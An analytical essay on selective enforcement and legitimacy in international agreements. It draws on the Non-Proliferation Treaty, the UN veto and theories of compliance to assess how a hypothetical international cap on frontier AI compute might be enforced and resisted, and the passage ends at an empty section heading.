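# Selective Enforcement, Double Standards and Legitimacy in International AI Agreements

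## What selective enforcement means, and where AI agreements stand

Selective enforcement means punishing some violators of a rule and not others for reasons outside the rule, such as alliance or power. Governments without nuclear weapons have long complained of this under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and African governments have complained of it at the International Criminal Court. The problem now matters for artificial intelligence because a few states hold most of the chips, companies and data centres behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An international limit on such models would depend on those states to enforce it, and they would have the strongest reasons to exempt themselves and their allies.

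Critics of uneven enforcement worry most about legitimacy, the belief that a rule or institution has a right to be obeyed, apart from any fear of punishment or hope of advantage. If weaker states stop seeing a limit on AI as legitimate, they may hide their work, delay complying or leave the agreement. Whether they would is disputed. As of December 2026, there is no binding global treaty on AI that could test this, so most of the evidence comes from older agreements.

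### Unequal rules, unequal inspection, unequal punishment

A double standard treats similar conduct differently. It can enter an agreement at several points, including the rules themselves. The text of the NPT, for example, lets France keep its nuclear warheads but forbids Brazil from building any. A treaty that openly gives two classes of members different duties is a two-tier treaty.

Inspection can be unequal even when the duty is the same. Suppose two countries both promise not to train an AI model above a certain size. Inspectors visit the first country's data centres but accept a signed letter from the second. Neither country has broken its promise yet, but if both did, the inspectors could catch only the first.

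Selective enforcement, strictly speaking, is unequal punishment for the same breach. For example, two countries might break an agreement in the same way, but one loses its supply of chips while the other, an ally of the chip-maker's government, receives a private diplomatic note.

These inequalities can occur separately. A two-tier treaty can be enforced evenly if every member that breaks its own duties meets the same response, and a treaty with identical duties can still be enforced only against weak states. One inequality can also lead to another. Inspectors who look harder in one country will find more violations there, so the record of punishments will look lopsided even if every violation they find draws the same penalty.

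An agreement can fairly treat some states differently. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. This was fair because the criterion was public and reflected a real difference in means, and the extension was temporary. A longer deadline for poorer states to write an AI law or train inspectors would be fair in the same way.

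Selective punishment is harder to identify. In the early 1990s Romania reported undeclared nuclear work by its former regime to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The IAEA passed the matter to the UN Security Council for information only. When Iran failed over a long period to report parts of its uranium enrichment programme, the IAEA's board found it in breach by a divided vote, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. Both countries had broken inspection duties, but Romania had changed its government and reported the violations itself, so the difference in treatment is weak evidence of bias. Anyone who alleges selective enforcement has to show that the cases were alike in the respects that matter under the rule.

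### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It has 191 members by the UN's count, or 190 if one accepts that North Korea left in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states, which are all the others. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), whose place Russia has taken, the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other country could qualify by testing later. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

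The main duties are these:

- Article I: the five nuclear-weapon states must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state outside the five to get them.
- Article II: all other members must not receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons.
- Article III: those other members must accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.
- Article IV: every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members should cooperate in supplying it.
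- Article VI: every member must negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

Most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with reactors and a promise that the five would work towards giving up theirs. The disarmament promise in Article VI is less precise than the ban in Article II. A country can break the ban on a particular day, and inspectors can gather proof of it, while the promise has no deadline and no inspectors. The International Court of Justice held unanimously in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but it set no timetable either.

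The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors audit the books, measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. This method can miss undeclared activity because it starts from what the country has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors were checking its declared sites.

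The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the model text of the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity. Countries that accept it agree to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and to let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors.

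The IAEA also has little power to punish. Its board can report a country to the Security Council, whose permanent members are the same five states. A country outside the five therefore faces stricter rules and compulsory inspection, and is judged by states that can veto any measure against themselves or an ally.

### Why writers on AI use the nuclear model, and where it fails

Nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk from AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses and could do enormous harm. A frontier model also needs many advanced chips, which only a few firms can make, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted. Several proposals would therefore control chips roughly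 as governments now control nuclear material. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", combines domestic regulation and benefit sharing with restrictions on supplies to states that stay out.

The nuclear parallel is weakest on inspection. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find than uranium. Once somebody releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can copy the model and run it without the chips that trained it. Nothing comparable is possible with nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early bomb programmes. No event has produced a shared sense of danger about AI like the one that followed Hiroshima.

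Two more differences between nuclear weapons and AI affect fairness. The first is that a nuclear test happens on a known date, which made the 1967 line easy to draw. AI capability comes in degrees and keeps rising, so a treaty would have to set its line at a chosen number, and any number will favour somebody. The most likely choice is a compute threshold, which imposes a limit or duty once training a model uses more than a set number of operations. The second difference is that a country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, which made the offer in Article IV possible. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the model to restrict is often also the model to share. Countries restricted by an AI treaty would therefore probably lose more than countries barred from having nuclear weapons.

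Hatz argues that the comparison is still worth making, because failures are also instructive and the cases need not match closely to show what will not work. The main example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead the same way. They think the NPT later succeeded because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the weapons from spreading. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also included in the review, warn that AI arrangements run by a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a charge critics have also made against the nuclear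 system.

This is one history with no comparison case, so it cannot establish what would happen with AI. It is a better guide to the politics of an unequal treaty than to the technical design of an AI inspectorate.

### Limits on AI in December 2026

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit the size or abilities of models. The limits that reach furthest across borders are national export controls, especially the American restrictions on advanced chips, which one government writes, revises and enforces.

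The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a government dialogue (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

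A summit in Washington followed, and on 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a further dialogue for November and a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls AI "super intelligence" and named the dialogue accordingly. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according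 to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent had said the November talks in Shenzhen would cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents met there for about an hour on 19 November, and the public result was a pledge about military AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

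The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, with no reference to military operations. Neither that account nor Bessent's reported remarks describe a separate session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work in practice. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to chips.

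So far, the two leading AI powers have a promise and a planned telephone line. There are no inspectors or penalties, so there is nothing to enforce. The arrangement matters here because these two powers are the ones taking part. Bessent's first stated aim, in May, was to keep models from third parties. The nuclear superpowers also found common ground in the 1960s on restricting third parties. Non-state actors are different from weaker states, but controls strict enough to stop non-state actors might well restrict weaker states too.

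On 28 September a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough of a framework for the world. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should be the main channel and that the system should be "fair and equitable", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has a seat in both the dialogue and the UN, so it gave up little by answering this way.

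The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all member states. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled its first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026. It is for discussing non-military AI only, and it cannot set binding limits, send inspectors or punish anyone. Smaller states can therefore speak in a forum that has no power over frontier AI, but they are not part of the talks between the two governments with the most power over it.

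### Who holds the computing power

The best-known figures on national shares of AI computing power date from March 2025. The United States then hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance in a dataset of AI supercomputers compiled by the research group Epoch AI, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries the rest. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal since, so these figures are only a rough guide to the shares in December 2026.

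They also count machines by location rather than by who uses them. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, which is why the American measures of November 2026 covered those centres too. Bessent said that month that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few because China was building its own supply. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported, though he had an interest in saying that the controls work.

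If the true shares are close to these figures, a high compute threshold would at first bind developers in only a handful of countries, and mainly in two. Those two states would also be the most able to detect and punish breaches elsewhere. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

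### What the evidence has to answer

Powerful states escape punishment more often, but this doesn't prove that enforcement is selective, because they may also break fewer rules, or different ones. Testing for selective enforcement requires comparing states that did much the same thing but differed in their power or allies.

Complaints of unfairness prove little about whether selective enforcement reduces compliance, so the evidence has to include what states did. Governments have good tactical reasons to complain, and many that complain go on obeying. Others break a rule and blame its unfairness, but might have broken it anyway for security or profit.

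Negotiators could try to reduce selective enforcement by writing penalties that follow automatically from a defined finding, or by giving inspectors the same access everywhere. But powerful states would have to agree to these terms first, and they may refuse to sign a treaty fair enough to satisfy everyone else.

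## Theories of why unfair enforcement weakens compliance

Governments obey most international rules most of the time, although there is rarely anyone to force them. The lawyer Thomas Franck tried to explain why in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) and the book *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990). He argued that some rules exert a "compliance pull", a pressure to obey that comes from the belief that states made the rule and apply it by a proper process. If he is right, selective enforcement weakens this pull, and the enforcers have to make up the loss with threats or payments.

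### Franck's four sources of compliance pull

As Franck restated the theory in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), a rule's pull depends on four properties:

- Determinacy: the text is clear enough for everyone to know what counts as a breach.
- Symbolic validation: age, ceremony or an emblem marks the rule as part of the established order.
- Coherence: the rule treats like cases alike, and any distinctions it draws rest on principles in general use.
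- Adherence: the rule follows from the higher rules about how states make law, such as the rules that treaties bind and that states are legally equal.

Vague rules are easy to reinterpret. A 1958 convention let coastal states claim the seabed as far out as they could exploit it, so the boundary moved with drilling technology. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention set distances and depths instead. For symbols, Franck points to lightly armed UN peacekeepers, whom much stronger forces usually leave alone.

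Selective enforcement damages coherence most. Franck describes rules that draw arbitrary lines as "checkerboarding", a term he borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In one of his examples, Dworkin opposes strict liability for accidents but would still rather apply it to makers of both cars and washing machines than to only one of them. Franck's own example is a plan to forgive the debts of poor countries whose names begin with A to M, which would help some countries but select them on a basis nobody could defend.

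Franck accepts some exceptions to rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) required members to give all trading partners the same terms, but allowed better terms for the poorest countries. Franck thinks this exception was coherent because it served the agreement's purpose of increasing trade for everyone, and because many other treaties also make allowances for poverty. An unwritten exception for allies has no such defence, because a country's friendship with the enforcer has no bearing on whether its AI model is dangerous. Other members also cannot tell from the text who will be punished, so they have to look at who the enforcer's friends are.

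### A compute cap with a national-security exemption

Suppose a treaty barred states from allowing anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations, unless the state's own government decided that national security required it. The threshold is arbitrary, but the rule is simple enough to test against Franck's list.

The cap is highly determinate, but the exemption undoes most of that because each government decides for itself whether it qualifies. The United States had a similar power when it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice except over "domestic" matters, and reserved the right to decide which matters were domestic. When Nicaragua sued over the mining of its harbours in the 1980s, American lawyers did not invoke this reservation, though Franck believes it would have ended the case. He thinks they were too embarrassed to tell the judges that an attack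 on Nicaraguan harbours was a domestic matter. A government could claim the "national security" exemption without such embarrassment, since almost any large model has some military use.

A new cap would also have no long history to give it symbolic authority, so that authority would have to come from a formal treaty conference or inspectors with a recognised emblem. Exemptions would be especially harmful early on, before states had formed a habit of complying.

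The military exemption is coherent in one respect, because many treaties, including the GATT, contain security exceptions. But the cap is meant to prevent dangerous models, and military models may be among the most dangerous. Although every government could formally claim the exemption, only those with enough chips could use it. Unlike the GATT exception that favoured the poorest members, it would therefore favour the strongest.

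Adherence would depend on who wrote the rule. A cap that all members negotiated, with a court to review national security claims, would be tied much more closely to state consent and equality than one that two governments drafted and imposed on others by controlling the chip supply.

Franck gives no weights for the four properties, so his theory cannot predict how much an exemption would weaken a rule's pull toward compliance. It can also become circular. If the only sign that a rule has lost legitimacy is that states disobey it, the loss of legitimacy cannot explain the disobedience, so researchers need separate evidence of what governments believed.

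### Fear, advantage and belief

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, the political scientist Ian Hurd (1999) distinguished three reasons for obeying a rule: coercion, or fear of punishment; self-interest, or a calculation that obeying is to one's advantage; and legitimacy. Selective enforcement has different effects under each of them.

A state that complies only because it fears punishment will break the rule when it expects not to be caught, and it has no reason to care how the enforcer treats others. If punishment for exceeding a compute cap were certain, a weak state would stay below the cap even if many American allies exceeded it unpunished. Selective enforcement would then weaken compliance only among those allies.

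A self-interested state keeps reassessing whether an agreement serves it, and will leave if it finds a better option. An exemption can therefore weaken compliance even if no state cares about fairness. States accept a cap on training partly to protect themselves from other countries' dangerous models. If exempt states keep training such models, the capped states give up just as much for less safety, and also fall behind the exempt ones.

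A state that accepts an enforcer as legitimate complies out of habit. It has come to see compliance as part of its own interests and needs a special reason to disobey, which visible favouritism can provide. Hurd argues that legitimacy takes many resources to build but fewer than coercion in the long run, so an enforcer that loses it must put more into surveillance and punishment.

A state that leaves after an ally escapes punishment might therefore have lost faith in the rule, or it might just have decided that complying no longer serves its interests. Hurd considers several ways to tell motives apart and finds them all imperfect. They include compliance rates, the reasons governments give for obeying, their excuses for disobeying, and whether others defend the rule when it is threatened. Compliance rates are the least useful, since all three motives can produce the same rate. Excuses are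 more informative, because a government that insists it stayed within the rules at least thinks its audience respects them, but the excuses may be insincere.

### From citizens to states

Franck also drew on the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) studied residents of Chicago. In the passage Franck quotes, Tyler distinguishes obeying a law because it seems just from obeying it because one believes the authority has a right to give orders. Tyler found that this belief depended heavily on procedural fairness: whether police and judges heard people out, treated them consistently, stayed neutral and gave reasons. People could accept a decision against them if they thought the process was fair. Psychologists and political scientists have since tested this idea in experiments.

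The idea does not transfer easily from citizens and police to states. A government, unlike a citizen, can opt out by refusing to sign a treaty or withdrawing from it. The governments that enforce a treaty are often rivals of the accused, whereas police officers are supposed to be neutral. Few governments ever face sanctions, so most would judge an AI agreement by watching what happened to others rather than from direct experience, which people do have with the police.

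States also have no feelings, and Hurd admits that treating them as single actors able to "feel" a rule's pull is contentious. Any sense of unfairness belongs to particular people, such as the minister who decides whether to sign, the official who answers inspectors or the executive who approves a training run. These people may disagree, and an election can replace some of them. To explain convincingly how unfairness weakened compliance, a researcher would need to identify who resented it and what they could decide.

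### Why hypocrisy can support a dominant state as well as weaken it

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that a dominant state needs others to accept its power, so it commits itself to general principles and builds institutions around them. Eventually its interests conflict with those principles. Judicious hypocrisy lets it act on its interests without renouncing the principles, but unrestrained hypocrisy destroys the acceptance it needs. This argument overlaps with the view that agreements must give great powers privileges in order to work, though Finnemore adds that great powers can overuse them.

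Finnemore and Henry Farrell explained why other states put up with this in an essay that Farrell (2013) posted under the title *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*. Allies complain only in private because they benefit from the order the United States maintains, fear retaliation if they criticise it, and worry that a shamed United States would drop its principles rather than follow them. Adversaries complain in public, but they persuade few people because their own records are poor.

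Public proof of a violation can end other states' silence about it. Chinese officials knew about American hacking before Edward Snowden leaked documents on it in 2013, but had avoided accusing the United States openly. After the leaks, silence would have looked weak, so they spoke out. By the same reasoning, a powerful state's secret breach of an AI cap might do little harm while only intelligence agencies knew of it, but a great deal once newspapers published the evidence.

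Later events were less dramatic than the essay predicted. It claimed that the leaks had forced Washington to abandon its campaign of naming and shaming Chinese hackers, but in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. *Hypocrisy Hype*, a reply to the essay, called the risk to the American-led order "vanishingly small", since Germany would not leave NATO over a bugged phone and China would not leave the World Trade Organization over hacking. Neither country left, but leaving a valuable organisation is an extreme response, and states could have cooperated less without doing so.

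The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, acknowledged the same arrangement at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, which was unusual for the leader of a country that had benefited from the rules-based order. *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* (Berry and Shelton, 2026) quotes him as saying that Canada had known the story of that order was "partially false" and that "the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient".

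Carney was speaking as President Trump threatened allies with tariffs and pressed to acquire Greenland. Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, observes that these threats to Western countries prompted the admission, while the wars in Gaza and Sudan and African debt had not. By Carney's account, Canada knew of the double standard and went along with it, and it objected publicly only when the order began to hurt Canada more. This fits self-interest better than the theory that unfairness itself drives states away.

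Some who benefited from the rules-based order did believe in it. The Lowy Institute's *Mark Carney wrong about rules based order*, a reply to Carney, argues that this belief was genuine and that the order was always a work in progress. Belief was weaker elsewhere. When a German participant in a Global Public Policy Institute programme praised the order, the South Africans present reacted with "horror and disbelief", according to the institute's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism and Honesty* (2026).

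### From perceived hypocrisy to non-compliance

Some governments might refuse to join an agreement that caps compute if they came to believe that the cap bound only weak states. They would expect to bear the limit in full while the leading AI states exempted themselves, and signing would give those states legal grounds to punish them. The best evidence for this theory would be a government that refused to sign until negotiators removed the exemption, then signed without any new payment or threat. If a government stayed out even after negotiators removed the exemption, or accepted unequal terms in return for chips, something other than unfairness was keeping it out.

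Some governments might sign an agreement and then do the minimum. They could let companies train models just below the cap, decline voluntary reporting and leave the regulator without staff. Governments also do these things under fair treaties, out of poverty or indifference. If unfair enforcement is the cause, effort should fall after a state with powerful allies escapes punishment for a breach, and it should fall further in countries without such allies than in similar countries that have them. Favouritism is a poor explanation if effort was minimal from the start or fell equally in both groups.

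Unfair enforcement could also make governments less cooperative with inspectors, which would be harder to detect. Inspectors rely on help that a treaty cannot fully compel, such as early notice, complete records and tip-offs about other countries. An official who expects the inspectors' findings to hurt only unprotected states has a reason to withhold that help. But a government may also obstruct inspectors to hide an illegal project or protect trade secrets. The most useful evidence would come from governments that gave full access until an ally of the enforcer got away with a breach, then restricted it, and later proved to have had nothing illegal to hide. If nearly all the governments that refused access turned out to be cheating, concealment would be the better explanation.

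Dissatisfied states could also set up rival institutions, perhaps with their own inspectors and chip suppliers. Gillwald attributes the founding of BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India and China formed in 2009, to a sense of "structural servitude" under the existing order. But BRICS is a weak example of states leaving unfair institutions, because its founders stayed in the International Monetary Fund, and Russia and China kept their vetoes in the UN Security Council. A new body with more equal rules would be stronger evidence if members transferred their obligations to it. If the leading members exempted themselves from its rules, they probably wanted power more than fairness.

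These reactions could make enforcement still more unequal. Hurd notes that coercion causes resentment and makes later voluntary compliance less likely. If enforcers respond to poor cooperation by tightening controls on the same weak states, they confirm the original complaint that enforcement is unfair. Enforcement spending would then rise without improving compliance.

### Hypocrisy as a pretext

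If a state would have broken the rule anyway, its complaint of hypocrisy is only a pretext, and fairer enforcement would not have prevented the breach. There is reason to suspect that some complaints are pretexts. *That hypocrite smokes two packs a day* (2024) notes that the non-aligned states of the Cold War condemned the British, French and Israeli invasion of Egypt in 1956 but said almost nothing about the Soviet invasion of Hungary at the same time. *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law* (Thomas, 2013) reports a related worry among lawyers that politicians call things "illegitimate" simply because they dislike them.

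A self-serving complaint can still be true, though. In *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, Drezner says that Russian and Chinese propaganda about American hypocrisy has had the advantage of containing some truth. This matters because a government that breaks a respected rule has to worry that others will help to punish it. If the enforcer has already let an ally off, other governments may find the violator's excuse plausible, or find it awkward to join in. Selective enforcement can therefore make breaches less risky even if the violator feels no resentment.

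A well-founded grievance may still fail to excuse a violation. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 with the Iranian regime's encouragement, Iran could point out that the embassy had helped the Shah's brutal secret police. According to Franck, neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice would consider this as a justification. He attributes this to the age and importance of diplomatic immunity, on which every government relies. A new compute cap would not have that standing, so excuses for violating it would probably be more persuasive.

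The timing of a violation can help show whether unfair enforcement motivated it or was only an excuse. If a government had ordered the chips and planned the training run before the enforcer spared an ally, the favouritism did not cause its decision. The favouritism may still have made other countries less willing to punish the violation. This would be supported if countries that had joined earlier penalties refused to join this one and cited the enforcer's leniency, even though they had no trade with the violator to protect.

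## The case that working agreements need privileges for great powers

Realists, who explain international politics by the power and interests of states, think an agreement that treats great powers like everyone else will usually fail. The great powers will stay out or leave, and nobody else is strong enough to enforce the rules. Realists therefore see a veto or an exemption for great powers as necessary to have an agreement at all. Their best-known example is the United Nations Security Council.

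### The veto of 1945

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, gave every member a veto over most decisions. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) recounts the League's poor record. The United States never joined, although its president had proposed the League. Japan vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria, then left. The League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and Stalin later cited the expulsion when he demanded a broad veto in the UN.

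The governments planning the UN agreed that great powers should be able to block action, but disagreed about whether they should be able to do so in their own disputes. American, British and Chinese officials at first wanted the country concerned to abstain. Stalin refused, and Roosevelt began to worry that the United States would have no vote in a dispute with Mexico. At Yalta in February 1945, the leaders agreed that a country must abstain from votes on settling its own dispute peacefully, but could still veto sanctions or force. According to the American Historical Association, critics charged that this made the Charter's whole structure of peace an illusion.

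Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. Australia's delegate, Herbert Evatt, accepted a veto over a "shooting-match", since the great powers would do the fighting, but opposed one over talks. The American senator Tom Connally told delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the charter. He ripped up a copy in front of them. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. American officials had feared that smaller nations would withdraw if a great power could block action against itself, but those nations signed.

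The veto also brought the United States into the UN. President Truman wrote that the Senate would have rejected any arrangement without a veto. The Senate had refused to ratify the League's covenant, but it approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. Realists add that forcing a great power to obey would mean a world war, so the Council could never safely have used the power that the veto took away.

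James agrees that there would have been no UN without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but shows that much else was still negotiable until the last weeks of talks. France had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and Roosevelt had for a time wanted one for Brazil. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, demanded a veto even over what the Council could discuss. Five days later Stalin called the matter insignificant and dropped the demand. The great powers needed some privilege, but at least one of them asked for more than it needed, and weaker states could not easily tell how much of what the great powers demanded was bluff.

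### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

Scholars have usually explained the NPT either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else, or as a bargain that most states accepted willingly. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which the treaty needs both coercion and consent.

The players are the two superpowers and all other states. Most of the others would rather go without nuclear weapons than live in a world where many countries have them, so they comply as long as they expect their neighbours to comply too. A few "spoilers" want the bomb whatever others do. Each superpower gains if fewer countries have nuclear weapons, but it has to threaten and sanction spoilers and give up the advantages of arming its own clients. Each also risks being exploited by the other. If Washington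 restrained its allies while Moscow armed its own, Washington would bear the burden of enforcement and fall behind Moscow.

The model predicts that the treaty will hold only if the superpowers enforce it together and there are few spoilers. Coercing the spoilers reassures the majority that their neighbours will not build a bomb, and the majority's willing compliance keeps enforcement manageable. The model also offers an explanation for the treaty's timing. The superpowers could have pushed for it in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Newly nuclear allies then proved hard to manage, as France did for the United States and China for the Soviet Union, and both superpowers became more willing to take on the work of enforcement.

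Coe and Vaynman found support for the model's predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. They concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Some historians doubt the explanation of the superpowers' motives. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany. Like Boudreaux and colleagues, he also argues that mutual vulnerability brought the superpowers together. He notes that the Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, when West Germany had already signed the treaty and India was useful against China. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that the model assumes two superpowers and asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

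Another model gives a reason for unequal treatment even among the states without nuclear weapons. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer paying other states to give up the bomb. Let *z* be what a state loses to a local rival by giving up the bomb, *c* the cost of building one, *a* the reward for joining and *d* the sanction for staying out. The state will join only if

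*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

If *z* is 9 and *c* is 4, the reward and the threatened sanction must together be worth at least 5. For a state in a milder rivalry, with *z* at 5, they need only be worth 1. Offering every state 5 would be wasteful, so the nuclear powers do better by offering all states a treaty with small rewards, adding private deals such as security guarantees for states that need more, and excluding or punishing those that demand too much. Even nuclear powers with no favourites would then treat states differently, because some states need larger inducements than others.

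Verdier's model omits the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. A state's willingness to join never depends, in the model, on whether those powers restrain themselves, so it cannot show that their privileges are harmless.

### Informal exceptions

A great power's privileges may be informal rather than written into an agreement. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that international organisations follow their formal rules in ordinary times but let powerful members override them informally when those members have a lot at stake. A state with good alternatives outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would hurt it badly, because everyone knows it could leave. Weak states can make that promise credibly because leaving would hurt them more than obeying.

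Stone describes an exchange in which weak states get a larger share of the votes than their power would earn them, and powerful states get temporary control when their vital interests are at stake. Stone's main case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where a weak executive board and closed procedures let the United States press for exceptions for borrowers it considers important.

Weak states can also leave if the exceptions become too common. In *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), Stone argues that meddling must therefore have a downside for the great power, usually bad publicity. The downside must be large enough to keep meddling rare, but small enough to keep the great power from leaving. It depends partly on the organisation's design. Meddling is hard where judges have to justify their decisions by legal reasoning, and easier where an executive has wide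 discretion.

Stone expects more informal control where power is very unequal and the leading state's interests change quickly. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. An AI inspectorate might therefore have the same written rules for all members, but a director who postpones a visit after a call from Washington or Beijing. This arrangement may offend states less than the NPT's open division into two classes, but it is selective enforcement in the strict sense, and other members could not know in advance who would be spared. Stone accepts that such privileges are dangerous when overused, and says the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world by favouring American preferences.

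### When an exemption costs more than it secures

The realist argument depends on exemptions turning a great power's net loss from joining an agreement into a net gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great power gains 10 because other states comply but would lose 14 by obeying every rule. Full membership would leave it 4 worse off, so it stays out. If a partial exemption cuts the loss from 14 to 4, the great power gains 6 overall and joins.

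The example can also include ten weaker states. Each gains 2 while it complies, and each one that stops complying reduces the great power's gain by 1. All ten comply if the great power is fully bound, but some stop if it is exempt. If the great power stays out, the weaker states can still run a less valuable agreement among themselves, worth 12 in total.

| Arrangement | Great power | Weaker states | Total |
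|---|---|---|---|
| Great power fully bound | −4 | 20 | 16 |
| Exempt, all ten comply | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Exempt, four stop complying | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Exempt, five stop complying | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Great power stays out | 0 | 12 | 12 |

If all ten weaker states tolerate the exemption, the realists are right by a wide margin. If four stop complying, the total is lower than if the great power were fully bound. The great power still prefers its exemption, so the others would have to pay it to give the exemption up. A payment of 7 would leave the great power with 3 and the others with 13, and both sides would be better off than under the exemption. But the ten governments may struggle to divide the payment, because each would like the others to make it.

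If five states stop complying, the exemption does more harm than good, even compared with leaving the great power out. The great power would still join because it gains 1, but the weaker states together lose 2.

The last comparison depends on why the five stopped. If they think the agreement is pointless while the great power is unrestrained, they would also abandon an agreement that it never joined, and the fallback would be worth much less than 12. If they are willing to obey the rule but refuse to be policed by a state that ignores it, they would stay in an agreement without the great power. The case for leaving a great power out is therefore stronger if weaker states care about legitimacy than if they care only about their own security.

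Negotiators would not know any of these numbers. A great power has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much it would lose from full membership, as Molotov's demand in 1945 suggests, and weaker states have the same incentive to exaggerate how many of them would leave.

### Whether the argument carries over to AI

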